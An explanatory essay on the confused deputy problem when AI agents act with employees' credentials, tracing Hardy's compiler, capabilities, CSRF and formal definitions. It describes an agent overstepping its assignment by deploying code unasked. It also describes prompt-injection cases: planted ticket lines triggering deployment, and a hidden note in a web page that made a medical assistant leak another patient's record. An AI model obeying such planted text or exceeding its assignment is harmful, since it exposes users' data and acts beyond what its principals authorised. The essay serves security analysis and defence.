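# The confused deputy problem when AI agents act with an employee's credentials

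## How an AI agent comes to hold an employee's access

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that holds authority for one purpose and uses it for another at someone else's prompting. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988. A deputy is any program that uses authority it got from someone else or holds on their behalf, and its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The problem has returned because companies now let AI agents work through their employees' accounts. An agent may read an engineer's files, send email from an analyst's account or change a manager's spreadsheets, and the systems it uses usually treat these actions as the employee's own.

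### Agents, credentials and requests

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. The model itself only produces text, so a surrounding program, often called a harness, gives it a list of tools for tasks such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads before choosing the next step. *How Claude Code works*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic to its coding agent, gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read those files, edit them and run the tests again. The user chose none of these six steps, and longer jobs involve dozens.

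Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat each tool call as the moment that matters for security, because that is when a model's plan affects another system. Their review cites a count of 177,436 tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, and a growing share of them take actions.

When a tool call reaches another system, such as a mail server or a payroll database, that system decides whether to allow it by checking a credential, which is anything the system accepts as proof of identity or access. Passwords, session cookies, tokens and keys are all credentials. A website gives the browser a session cookie after a login, and the browser attaches it to every later request so that the user doesn't have to log in again. A token is a string that a server issues to a program, usually for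 a limited time or a limited set of uses. A key is a long secret that a program presents where a person would type a password.

The server makes this decision with two checks. Authentication matches the credential to an account. Authorization determines whether that account may do what was requested, for instance because its owner has the role of payroll manager. If both checks pass, the server carries out the request and typically logs the account's name. In an ordinary system, neither check covers the reason for the request.

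Many credentials are also bearer credentials, so whoever presents one needs no further proof. Surapani and colleagues point out that if the credential is a fixed key, the receiving system cannot distinguish the intended agent from one that an attacker has taken over. Stronger designs also make the sender prove that it controls a secret key. This stops a thief from replaying a stolen token, but it does not show that the model picked the tool for an authorised purpose.

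### How the access reaches the agent

An agent gets an employee's access most directly when the employee starts it from the terminal, the window in which programmers type commands. A program started there runs under the employee's user account, so it can open the files that the employee can open. It also inherits environment variables, which are named values that the terminal passes to every program it starts, and developers often keep keys and tokens in them. If the employee has already logged in to a command-line tool, the program can use that tool without logging in again. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." The same is true of coding agents in general. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) observes that an agent on a personal laptop has the same access permission as its user.

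Harnesses can check an agent's actions before they happen. Claude Code can ask the employee before it edits files or runs commands, or it can have a second model review actions and block those it judges unsafe. But these checks decide only whether a command runs, and Anthropic warns that a command the employee has approved can still write anywhere the employee's user account can.

A sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around running commands, goes further, but it is off by default in Claude Code. Anthropic notes that even with the sandbox on, commands can by default read nearly the whole computer, including credential files, and that the product has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so someone has to name each file and variable. The sandbox also doesn't cover the agent's own file-reading tool, which follows separate rules. The University of Vermont's help page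 *Claude Code permissions sandboxing* explains which control covers what and warns that users can loosen some of the sandbox limits. An employer can close most of these gaps with careful settings, but all of them remain open when an employee installs the program and uses it with its default settings.

A browser agent gets its access from open sessions. Anthropic's browser extension shares the browser's login state, including its cookies, so the agent can reach any site where the employee is already signed in without needing a password. It hands control back when it meets a login page. OpenAI's Atlas browser, which OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* told users to leave by August 2026, had logged-in and logged-out modes. In the logged-out mode the agent used no existing cookies, and OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* recommended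 it as a way to reduce the risk of attackers getting the agent to act "as you" on signed-in sites. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent works in a separate, virtual browser, where it has no logins until the user takes over and signs in. After that, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the cookies persist from one session to the next. An employee who signs in for one task therefore gives the agent access during later ones, unless they sign out.

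Office assistants usually rely on tokens. The employee clicks a button to connect the assistant to mail, calendar or documents, and the service issues a token that lets the assistant fetch data in the employee's name. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work, an agent of this general kind, in its July 2026 release notes for ChatGPT Business (*ChatGPT Business catatan rilis*). It works across connected apps and files and can run tasks on a schedule, when the employee may not be watching.

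Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, retells an invented scenario from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software. In the scenario, a chief financial officer sets up an agent in a group chat, and the agent logs in with the officer's credentials. When a junior analyst asks it about the compensation budget, the agent fetches budget files and executive salary schedules. The file system allows this because the officer may see them, and the answer appears in the channel for everyone to read. The access belonged to the officer, but the requester, the person whose words caused the agent to act, was the analyst, a distinction that most software doesn't make.

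### An account of its own

An employer can instead give the agent its own account, as companies have long done for backup programs and other automated jobs. The agent then presents its own credential, the server checks the agent's permissions, and the log records the agent's name. The employer can make those permissions narrower than any employee's and can close the account without locking a person out.

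It is more work, though, and it doesn't suit agents perfectly. An ordinary automated job runs the same program against the same resources every night. An agent, as Surapani and colleagues note, picks its tools and takes in outside text while it runs, so the employer has to guess in advance what access it will need. If the employer grants too much, an agent that serves a whole department may have access that some of its users lack.

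Some arrangements let an agent use an employee's access without holding the employee's credential. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, the virtual machine holds only a short-lived credential for that session. The employee's credential for GitHub, the code-hosting service, stays outside the machine, and a go-between program attaches it to outgoing requests. A hijacked agent would find no lasting GitHub credential there to steal. But GitHub still decides what the session may change based on the access the employee connected, according to Anthropic, so the agent still acts with the employee's authority.

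### Ambient authority, permission and assignment

The terminal and browser routes both give the agent ambient authority, which applies to every action a program takes without the program specifying which authority it is using. When an agent uploads code, for example, it runs the upload command, and the command finds the key automatically. The agent does not have to choose a key or state what it is for. The same key remains available to any command the agent runs next.

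*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that runs in a container, a sealed-off environment on a shared machine, with keys in its environment variables and a network connection. The agent has to be able to run commands because its job includes running tests. But any command it runs can also read the keys and send them out over the network, even when every tool works as designed. That includes a command the agent picked up from instructions planted in a project's documentation. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) explains that new processes inherit cloud keys and similar credentials because the harness did not remove them first. Anthropic provides a setting that removes credentials from every process Claude Code starts, but someone has to know about it and turn it on.

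Ambient authority matters more because an employee's access rarely matches the job they hand to the agent. Permissions are what a system lets the holder of a credential do, while an assignment is what the employee asked or authorised the agent to do. If someone in accounts asks an agent to summarise this month's unpaid invoices, the assignment covers reading a few dozen documents and writing one page. The account's permissions may also cover reading every invoice the company has ever received, changing suppliers' bank details and emailing every supplier. The server has a record of the permissions, but the assignment exists only in the request the employee typed, and part of it only in the employee's head.

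Surapani and colleagues argue that a request like "triage these tickets" states a goal, and that the model has to infer the operations. Such a request is hard to turn into rules a server could enforce. It does not come with a machine-checkable document that limits the task to specific operations, objects, recipients and a time window. The permissions in an ordinary token are much less precise. For example, "files.read" does not specify which files, for what purpose, or that the access should end when the task does.

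*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes a related problem with coding agents, whose fixed permissions do not distinguish between an action the developer asked for and one that malicious content triggered. Cutting permissions to a minimum is an obvious answer, but the survey acknowledges that an agent cannot finish a task without the tools that the task turns out to need.

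Employers have long given employees access to more than each task requires. They don't list which of the thousand files in a shared folder an accountant may open on a given day, but trust the accountant to open the right ones.

### Impersonation and delegation

When a program acts for a person, the server receiving its request may or may not be able to tell. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, names these two cases. It is an internet standard for swapping one token for another in OAuth, the widely used system that lets people give one application access to their data in another.

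In the standard, impersonation means that the program receives a credential identifying the employee, and within the limits of that credential the server cannot tell the two apart. The term does not imply fraud. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token shows the server that the program is acting on the employee's behalf.

The difference is visible in the token itself, which is often a signed list of short statements. Simplified, with "sub" for the subject of the token and "act" for the actor, the relevant lines look like this:

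```
Impersonation:   "sub": "employee",  "scope": "mail files"

Delegation:      "sub": "employee",  "scope": "mail files",
                 "act": { "sub": "agent" }
```

An impersonation token gives the server only the employee's name to check and log, while a delegation token names the employee as the subject and the agent as the actor. An employer could therefore write a rule that lets the employee delete a mailbox but refuses the same request when an agent is the actor. If the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, the token can list both, one nested inside the other. But the standard requires servers to base their decision only on the subject and the current actor, and earlier actors are listed just for information.

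Jones and colleagues allow impersonation to be limited in scope and time, even to a single use, and the impersonating token in their worked example expires after an hour. The terminal and browser routes involve no such token exchange. The agent uses the credentials already available there, which is the broadest form of impersonation because it can do everything the employee can for as long as the login lasts. The office assistant's token tends to fall between these cases. It can carry a label for the application that requested it, so the mail service may be able to identify the caller as an assistant, although the token's permissions are still a portion of the employee's.

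Delegation provides the better record. Its token identifies the employee and the agent, but not who requested the action. The token would look the same whether the request came from the employee or from an instruction in a stranger's email, an attack known as prompt injection.

Employers give people access because they have checked who those people are and how reliable they have been, but a program now uses that access. AI developers are employers too, and in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that build them, perhaps with different permissions and safeguards from the public versions. How far does an employee's trustworthiness limit what can go wrong when an agent holds their credentials?

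## The original confused deputy: Hardy's compiler

In the case that gave the confused deputy its name, a company lost its billing records because a user typed a file name where a program let users enter one. No stolen password was involved. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) calls it "a nearly true story" with inessential details changed, and places the events about eleven years earlier, around 1977.

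### The compiler and the billing file

The company was Tymshare, which sold time on computers that many users shared. It offered a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX, and users started it by typing "RUN (SYSX)FORT". They could also name a file where the compiler would write debugging output to help them find mistakes in their code.

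Tymshare also wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so its programmers had the compiler record statistics in a file called (SYSX)STAT. The compiler therefore had to be able to write in SYSX even when the user who started it could not. The programmers gave it a "home files license", which let a program write files in its own directory.

The billing file, (SYSX)BILL, was in the same directory. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system let it open the file for writing, and the debugging output replaced the billing information. Hardy gives no motive for the user, and the result would be the same whether or not the user meant harm.

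Hardy considers three ways to fix this by having the compiler check the file name before it writes, and rejects them all. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but that name didn't exist when the programmers wrote this part of the compiler, and some users might have legitimate access to the directory. Or it could refuse only (SYSX)BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler every time a new one appeared. All three versions fail because the compiler can't determine from a file's name whether this user may write to it.

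Hardy also points out that the code for debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it. It became wrong when they added the licence, although nobody had touched that code. To notice the problem, someone would have had to check every case where the compiler wrote a file, and even then it wasn't clear what to change. An employer makes the same kind of change by connecting a working AI agent to one more system.

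The operating system's rules for opening files had a similar problem. Each time Tymshare added a clause that let programs open more files, it created security holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

### Two sources of authority

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler serving two masters without being able to keep their authority apart. The user gave it their authority by starting it, and the licence gave it Tymshare's. It was supposed to use the licence for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output, but when it asked to open a file, it had no way to specify which authority to use.

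The compiler needed to write in SYSX. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes the problem as the compiler using legitimate access for the wrong purpose. Tymshare could have protected the billing records by limiting the compiler's licence to the statistics file. But Hardy notes that the statistics file needs protection too. A user could still have named (SYSX)STAT as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler would have overwritten the statistics. Narrower permissions reduce the damage a confused deputy can do, but they don't stop it from using its remaining access for the wrong purpose.

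A deputy can legitimately do things for people who couldn't do them directly. In *Permity*, a mailing-list thread that David Nicol began in 2026, the computer scientist Alan Karp gives the example of a web server. Visitors have no permission to read the file that holds the home page, but the server's job is to read it and show them the contents. In the same thread, Mark Miller classes the confused deputy as one of many bugs in which someone ends up with more authority than anyone intended.

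Tymshare's first repair was a new system call (a request that programs can make to the operating system) that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could switch to the user's authority before opening the debugging file. If the user had named (SYSX)BILL, the operating system would check the user's access and refuse to open the file.

This worked for the compiler, but some of Tymshare's other applications needed more than two authorities. The system also controlled things besides files, each with its own mechanism. Hardy found no obvious way to generalise the patch, and the changes spread through the operating system.

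### The capability solution

Hardy's preferred solution was to pass capabilities instead of file names. A capability, in this sense, is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and gives its holder access to it. A program that holds a capability for writing to a file can write to it without giving the file's name or passing a further check.

When installing the compiler, Tymshare would give it a capability for the statistics file. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it. The compiler would then write statistics using Tymshare's capability and debugging output using the user's. A user with no right to write to (SYSX)BILL would have no capability for that file, and so could not pass one to the compiler. The attack would fail before the compiler made any decision, and the compiler would not need the files' names.

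People don't have to handle these references themselves. In *Access Control*, Laurie (2009) explains how a word processor could open a document this way. On an ordinary system, the user picks a file in a dialog box, the dialog returns the file's name, and the word processor asks the operating system to open it. The operating system checks only whether the user may read the file, so the word processor could ignore the user's choice and open any other file the user may read. On a capability system, the dialog belongs to a trusted part of the system and returns a capability to read the chosen file. The user sees the same dialog, but the word processor can read only that file.

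Hardy had worried that a system built this way would fill its storage with capabilities. He reports that capabilities instead replaced so many other mechanisms that the systems were usually smaller than comparable ones without them. This is an insider's account, since Hardy worked for Key Logic, the company behind the capability-based operating system KeyKOS, and he gives no measurements. He also warns that systems that added capabilities to their traditional mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both.

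### The dispute over access lists

Most systems control access with lists instead. An access control list belongs to a resource, such as a file, and records who may do what with it. Many people in computer security have thought that the choice between lists and capabilities makes no difference, because both record the same facts. For Hardy's compiler, the facts would be these:

| | User's own file | (SYSX)STAT | (SYSX)BILL |
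|---|---|---|---|
| User | write | no access | no access |
| Compiler, through its licence | no access | write | write |

An access control list stores one column of such a table with each file, while a capability system stores one row with each user or program. Described this way, the two look equivalent.

Miller and colleagues call this the Equivalence Myth. They argue that the table is a snapshot that leaves out how entries change and how a program refers to a file. With access lists, a program needs a separate way to pick out a file, usually a name, and anyone can name a file they aren't allowed to open. With capabilities of Hardy's kind, the only way to pick out a file is to hold a reference that also grants access. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority" and argue that no access-list system can have it.

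They also compare ambient authority to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. Someone with keys can label each one with its purpose and use it only for that. But a deputy that tries every key on the ring until one fits is as easily confused as one with no keys. They conclude that the prospects for avoiding confused deputies are hopeless under ambient authority, better with separate keys, and best when a reference to a resource cannot be separated from access to it.

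Hardy left it as an exercise for the reader to show that access lists don't solve the problem. Suppose a user names the statistics file, (SYSX)STAT, as the place for debugging output. The operating system then receives two requests to write to the same file, both from the same program started by the same user. It should allow the request that records statistics and refuse the one that writes the user's output. But an access list that checks only the user, program and file must either allow both or refuse both.

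Tyler Close's paper *ACLs don't* argues more generally that access lists cannot produce correct access decisions when more than two parties are involved, because the information needed is lost as one program passes a message to the next. In Hardy's example, nothing in the compiler's request to the operating system showed that the user had chosen the file name.

In a mailing-list post also titled *Capability Myths Demolished*, Frantz (2015) quotes and answers Jerry Leichter, who admired the 2003 paper but thought its argument was unfair. Leichter said it defends capabilities with clever extensions but doesn't discuss whether access lists could have extensions too. He remembered that VMS, an older operating system, combined several lists, so that one attached to the running program could take effect. He also thought the paper picked examples that suit capabilities. Frantz replied that the paper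 uses no extensions, since systems with this kind of capability go back to the 1970s.

Leichter is right that access lists can be more refined than the ones in the paper, and a list for each program would catch some attacks. But it wouldn't protect the statistics file, because the same program writes to it in both normal use and an attack. To protect that file, the compiler would have to specify to the operating system whose authority each request relies on, which amounts to switching hats.

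Access lists and capabilities can work together. Laurie suggests using access lists to decide which capabilities a program gets, but adds that this gains nothing by itself if the system gives every program all of its user's capabilities. An access list can be changed at any time, but a capability generally stays as it is once handed out, so capability systems need another way to revoke access. Miller and colleagues answer that the owner can hand out access to a go-between, which forwards requests to the resource until the owner switches it off.

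### Attacks that capabilities do not stop

The argument so far might suggest that capabilities put an end to confused deputies. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, tested that idea mathematically and found that it is false. They designed a very small programming language in which pieces of code run with different levels of authority, and one piece belongs to an attacker. Then they defined what it means for a system to be free of confused deputy attacks. In slightly simplified form:

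```
final(c, r) = the value in location r after a completed run
              in which the attacker's code is c

For every c, and every location r the attacker wants to change,
at least one of these holds:

(1) final(c, r) = final(c', r) for every other attacker program c'
(2) some attacker program, run alone with the attacker's own
    authority, can leave the value final(c, r) in r
```

Under the first condition, the attacker has no influence on the final value. Under the second, the attacker could have written that value without a deputy. A confused deputy attack is any case in which neither condition holds.

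Rajani and colleagues then compared four ways of running programs in this language. One uses ordinary access control, another uses capabilities, and the other two use provenance tracking, which labels each value according to the least trusted source that has influenced it. The system blocks a value with a low label from being written to a location that requires a higher one. The simpler form tracks values only as the program reads and copies them. The full form also tracks influence through branching, so if untrusted data determines which branch of the code runs, everything written in that branch gets a low label.

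| How the attacker uses the deputy | Access control | Capabilities | Simple tracking | Full tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies the location to write to, as in Hardy's case | not stopped | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| Supplies a value that the deputy copies into a protected location | not stopped | not stopped | stopped | stopped |
| Sets a yes-or-no flag that decides which of two fixed values the deputy writes | not stopped | not stopped | not stopped | stopped |
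| Supplies a value that the deputy writes through a privileged reference already in memory | not stopped | not stopped | stopped | stopped |

Capabilities stop the attack in Hardy's story because the attacker has to supply a reference and doesn't have one. In the other three cases, the deputy already has the reference, and the attacker only affects what the deputy writes with it. Rajani and colleagues call the first kind of attack explicit designation and the others implicit designation.

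The paper does prove that capabilities prevent every attack if the program meets certain conditions. Roughly, neither the privileged code nor the initial memory may contain a reference to any location that the attacker wants to change but cannot write to directly. A deputy normally needs such references to do its job. The paper says the conditions are so strict that they make the language useless "for almost all practical purposes".

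The conditions exempt code that the programmer has explicitly endorsed, meaning marked as intentionally acting for someone else. Any realistic version of Hardy's story would need this exception. In the retelling by Rajani and colleagues, the compiler bills customers itself, and a customer can legitimately change the bill by submitting a longer program. Hardy's statistics file needs the exception too, because what the compiler records there depends on the code people give it. Someone has to decide which influences are acceptable, even in a system that uses capabilities.

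Full tracking prevents all the attacks without such conditions on the program or its memory, again except in endorsed code. But it slows programs down and blocks some harmless programs. One example it blocks has no attacker, only a less trusted value that determines what the program writes to a more trusted location.

Specialists still disagree about whether cases like the copied value count as confused deputy attacks. Rajani and colleagues compare the copied value to an SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the web server passes them on. The server uses the authority it was meant to use, but the content is wrong. In *Is this a confused deputy?* (2025), Karp imagines that Alice keeps a file for each letter of the alphabet and adds each word to the files for the letters it contains. Bob runs a service that tells her which files to update. If Bob names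 a wrong file, Alice uses her own permissions to overwrite it. Mike Stay replied that this looked to him more like a type error, meaning that Alice's program should have accepted only files of the right kind.

Hardy's diagnosis fits the narrower use of the term better, because his compiler used the wrong one of its two authorities. The definition by Rajani and colleagues covers more of the ways an outsider can do damage through a trusted program. The broader definition matters for an AI agent, which may read a stranger's text and then write to a file that its user did ask it to change.

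### The same fault in a web browser

Hardy's problem can also arise without a compiler or a shared computer. Web browsers have had it for decades, through an attack called cross-site request forgery. Filippo Valsorda's essay *Cross-Site Request Forgery* (2025) defines it as a confused deputy attack and gives an example. An attacker's web page contains a form addressed to a payment site, already filled in to send 1,000,000 to the attacker. When someone visits the page, their browser sends the form and, if they are logged in to the payment site, automatically attaches their session cookie. The payment site receives a valid cookie and a properly completed form, so it transfers the money.

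The attacker never learns what the cookie contains and doesn't need to see the site's reply. *New Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks*, a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, quotes an explanation that websites typically verify only that a request came from an authorised user's browser, not that the user made it.

The IETF's *Cookies* (2025), the internet standards body's technical specification for cookies, gives nearly the same diagnosis as Miller and colleagues. It describes cookies as a form of ambient authority that encourages websites to separate designation from authorisation. In the forged payment, the attacker supplies the web address, which designates what to act on, and the browser supplies the cookie, which authorises the action, just as the user supplied a file name and the compiler supplied a licence. The IETF's steering group approved the specification as a proposed standard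 in December 2025, according to the IESG's *Protocol Action* (2025), so the weakness is well known to the people who maintain it.

Browsers still attach the cookies because other features depend on it. Many companies let people log in once to use several sites, which often relies on one site sending another a request with cookies attached. Browser makers tried to withhold cookies from the riskier cross-site requests by default, but Valsorda reports that the change mostly failed because it broke too many sites. Hardy had the same experience with his rules for opening files.

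Websites therefore have to protect themselves, classically by putting a large random number in each genuine form and rejecting any submission without it. The attacker's page can't include the number because the attacker doesn't know it. Laurie points out that this number is a capability, since whoever submits the form must hold something that grants access to that particular action. The drawback is that developers have to add it to every form.

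In a newer method, the browser labels each request to show whether it came from the same site or a different one. All major browsers have sent this label since 2023, and Valsorda recommends that sites use it to reject cross-site requests that would change anything. Willison (2026) describes replacing the random numbers with this check in Datasette, an open-source data tool, after finding them "something of a pain". The check works because the browser keeps track of which site each request came from. Hardy's compiler also had the information it needed, since it handled statistics and debugging output as separate jobs, but it had no way to include that information in a request to open a file.

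## When an agent with an employee's access counts as a confused deputy

In Hardy's Tymshare example, the user could not write to the billing file, but the compiler could, and it did so because of what the user typed. The definition now in use generalises this: a confused deputy has a privilege that the requester lacks, and uses it because of the request. Whether an AI agent with exactly the access of the employee who started it meets this definition depends on who counts as the requester.

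### The definition in symbols

*Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) sets out four conditions. U is the user and D is the deputy. A privilege is a pair (o, r) of an operation and the resource it acts on, and Priv(U) is the set of all U's privileges.

```
A confused deputy occurs when, for some privilege (o, r):

(o, r) ∉ Priv(U)                            U lacks the privilege
(o, r) ∈ Priv(D)                            D has the privilege
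U sends a request req to D
as a consequence of req, D executes (o, r)
```

In Hardy's story, o is "write" and r is the billing file. An administrator could check the first two conditions by looking up permissions, but checking the last one requires knowing what caused the write. A compiler that overwrote the billing file every night at midnight, regardless of what users typed, would be faulty but not a confused deputy.

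Read literally, the conditions also cover deputies that are doing their job. For example, a payment gateway has authority over the banking system that a customer lacks, and it moves money because the customer asked. Gallo deals with this by counting what a person is entitled to cause, as well as what they can do directly. The customer is entitled to cause the payment, so the gateway is not a confused deputy.

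Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, express nearly the same idea as a graph. Its nodes are users, files, databases, tools and the agent itself, and R is the set of permitted links between them. A confused deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses a target and:

```
(s_user,  s_target) ∉ R        the user may not access the target
(s_agent, s_target) ∈ R        the agent may
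```

In one example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The employee is not allowed to read the human resources database, but the agent is, because it also does administrative work. The agent runs the query.

The two definitions differ on what counts as the requester. Siu and colleagues define s_user as the logged-in user who started the task. Gallo's U can be any principal that has a set of privileges and sends a request, including a service account.

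### An agent with exactly the employee's access

Suppose an employee starts an agent from the terminal and it has exactly the same access as the employee. If the employee is U and the agent is D, then Priv(D) = Priv(U). Neither has a privilege the other lacks, so the agent can never meet the definition. Even if a stranger's email caused it to send the whole customer database to a competitor, it would not count as a confused deputy, because the employee also had permission to send the database. The graph version of the definition gives the same result.

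Miller and colleagues describe a confused deputy as a program that has to manage authority from several sources. This older description doesn't obviously fit either, since the agent's only source is the employee, while Hardy's compiler had two. According to *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of web pages that lead agents to leak data, the uncertainty in traditional cases is about which principal the deputy is serving, but with these agents it is about what the principal intended.

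The definition applies if the requester is whoever wrote the text that led the agent to act. If a stranger's email causes the agent to send out the database, the agent has used a right that the stranger lacks. Rajani and colleagues already define the problem this way, starting from whoever influenced the result. Surapani and colleagues also treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content causes the agent to act with a human user's authority.

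Surapani and colleagues describe an agent's situation with two graphs, one showing who passed authority to whom and the other showing where content came from and where it can go. An outsider's email appears only in the content graph, because the outsider never received or passed on any authority. Someone who looks only at the authority graph will see the employee and the agent but won't see a problem.

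*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a confused deputy as a program that a "less-authorized caller" induces to misuse its authority. It proposes limiting an agent to the privileges shared by everyone in the chain of delegation. If the chain contains only the employee and the agent, the agent can still do everything the employee can. The limit would stop instructions in a stranger's email only if the stranger counted as part of the chain.

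Treating the writer as the requester stretches Gallo's wording. Someone who files a bug ticket sends it to the company's ticket system, and the agent happens to read it later. In discussing AI agents, Gallo treats a document with planted instructions as part of the material the agent handles for the user, and doesn't treat its author as a separate requester. Gallo looks instead at how much authority the user's request carried.

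### The authority a request carries

In Gallo's model, a person making a request selects a subset of their privileges, Priv(U), for it. This subset is called C₀. If Bob may read and write a book, he can make a request that carries only the right to write it. Each later step may use some or all of the privileges in C₀, but no others.

Gallo (2026), in *Beyond Proof of Possession*, builds a new definition of the confused deputy on this set. In simplified form:

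```
A confused deputy occurs when, for some request req and effect e:

req caused e
e uses the privilege (o, r), and D carries it out
(o, r) ∉ C₀(req)                  the request did not carry the privilege
D has (o, r) from a source other than the request
```

This version compares the privilege the agent used with those the request carried, rather than with the person's full set of permissions. This removes the difficulty with the employee's agent. A request for a summary carries only the right to read, so an agent that responds by sending out the database has used a privilege the request didn't carry. That privilege came from another source, such as the login left open in the terminal. Gallo notes that this version also covers privileges the requester has but deliberately left out of the request.

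C₀ is close to the assignment, which ordinary software doesn't record. Gallo leaves open how a system should choose C₀, and an employee who starts an agent from the terminal doesn't choose it either. If C₀ is what the employee technically handed over, it equals Priv(U), and the original difficulty returns. If it is what the employee meant to hand over, someone has to work that out from a sentence like "summarise this ticket".

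### One bug ticket, three causes

An engineer can read mail, change code and deploy, which means putting a new version of the software into use. The engineer asks an agent to summarise a bug ticket. The agent reads the ticket, writes the summary and then deploys the version of the code it is working on. The people involved have these privileges:

```
Priv(engineer)  = { read mail, read tickets, file tickets,
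                    change code, deploy }
Priv(agent)     = Priv(engineer)
Priv(colleague) = { read mail, read tickets, file tickets,
                    change code }
Priv(outsider)  = { file tickets }

C₀, as the engineer meant it = { read this ticket }
```

Suppose an outsider, perhaps a customer, adds a line to a ticket saying that the fix is ready and should go live at once. The outsider isn't allowed to deploy, but the agent is, and it deploys because of that line. If the outsider counts as the requester, the agent is a confused deputy. Siu and colleagues would classify the case as indirect prompt injection, which they define as an action that an unauthenticated source instructed and that doesn't serve the user's task. It isn't a confused deputy in their sense, because the engineer who started the task is allowed to deploy.

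**A colleague asks for a deployment in a ticket.** The colleague works on the same code but has no right to deploy. An agent that deploys in response is also a confused deputy, and the case is closer to Hardy's story because the requester is a legitimate user with less access than the deputy. The colleague need not have meant any harm. "Can you push this out today?" is a normal thing to write to an engineer, who would then decide whether to do it. The case fits poorly with Siu and colleagues' definitions. If the colleague is logged in and counts as an authenticated source, they wouldn't class the request as indirect prompt injection. They wouldn't class the agent as a confused deputy either, because the engineer is allowed to deploy. The deployment fails only their separate test of whether the action served the task.

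If the colleague had the right to deploy, the agent would not be a confused deputy under the four conditions, because the colleague could have deployed directly. This would be true even though the engineer never asked for a deployment and the log shows the engineer's name.

Suppose an agent is asked to summarise a ticket that describes a bug, and it finds the cause, corrects the code and deploys the fix without being told to. This should be called overreach rather than a confused deputy problem, because there is no attacker and no one with less access asked for the deployment. The agent had permission to deploy but went beyond its assignment. Siu and colleagues divide this kind of failure into task drift and capability misuse. In task drift, the work as a whole moves away from what the user asked for, as when a cooking assistant sent to buy ingredients also orders a frying pan because the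 recipe recommends one. In capability misuse, the agent keeps to the task but takes an action that doesn't belong in it, as when the assistant looks up the user's medical records before suggesting recipes.

| | Outsider's ticket says to deploy | Colleague's ticket says to deploy | Nobody says to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallo's four conditions, engineer as requester | no | no | no |
| Gallo's four conditions, writer of the ticket as requester | yes | yes | no |
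| Gallo's later definition, with C₀ as the engineer meant it | yes | yes | yes |
| Siu and colleagues | indirect prompt injection | neither that nor a confused deputy, if the colleague counts as authenticated | task drift or capability misuse |

Gallo's later definition also covers overreach, because the engineer's request started the work that ended in a deployment but carried no right to deploy. This broad definition is reasonable if the aim is to block every action outside the assignment. But Hardy's user chose the file that the compiler overwrote, whereas nobody chose the deployment here. Limiting the term "confused deputy" to cases where a less privileged person's words caused the action keeps it distinct from overreach.

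Even then, the line between the outsider's ticket and the unprompted deployment is less sharp than the table suggests. In the unprompted case, the ticket gave the agent information, not an instruction, but it still influenced the agent, which would not have changed the code without reading about the bug. Siu and colleagues define an instruction as an input that caused an action, and they acknowledge that this treats influence as all or nothing when it is a matter of degree. A ticket that says customers are losing data every minute until someone deploys a fix states a fact, but it also strongly hints that the agent should deploy one.

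Whether an agent counts as a confused deputy can also depend on its assignment. If the engineer had told the agent to follow any instructions in the ticket, the engineer would have let the ticket's author cause a deployment. That might be careless, but the agent would be doing what the engineer asked. Siu and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that follows a recipe from a website. The instruction to bake at 350°F comes from a stranger, but the agent's task is to follow it.

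### A shared agent with more access than its user

The definition applies directly when one agent serves many people and has privileges that each of them lacks, because the logged-in user is then the requester. The salary query is one example. Another is the finance chief's agent in a group chat, which used the chief's login to answer a junior analyst.

The security company Quarkslab built a demonstration of such an agent, a medical assistant that patients use to ask about their own records. The language model could call a tool that took a patient's number and returned that patient's history. The logged-in user was patient 1:

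```
Priv(patient 1) = { read record 1 }
Priv(agent)     = { read every record }
```

When patient 1 asked for patient 2's history, the assistant provided it. Quarkslab then added a sentence to the model's standing instructions saying it could access only the logged-in patient's records, and the same request failed. But when patient 1 submitted a web page made to look like a diabetes study, with a hidden note asking for patient 2's full history, the assistant gave out the record again.

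The fix was a few lines of code in the tool, which now compares the number in the request with the logged-in patient's number and refuses if they differ. In a shorter version, the model can't supply a number, and the tool always fetches the logged-in patient's record. The attack failed when Quarkslab repeated it with the original, weaker instructions.

The same check would not protect the engineer. Before deploying, the tool would look up whether the logged-in user may deploy, find that the engineer may, and go ahead. The check works for the medical assistant because the logged-in user is the person making the request, whereas the engineer's agent is acting on a request from the person who wrote the ticket.

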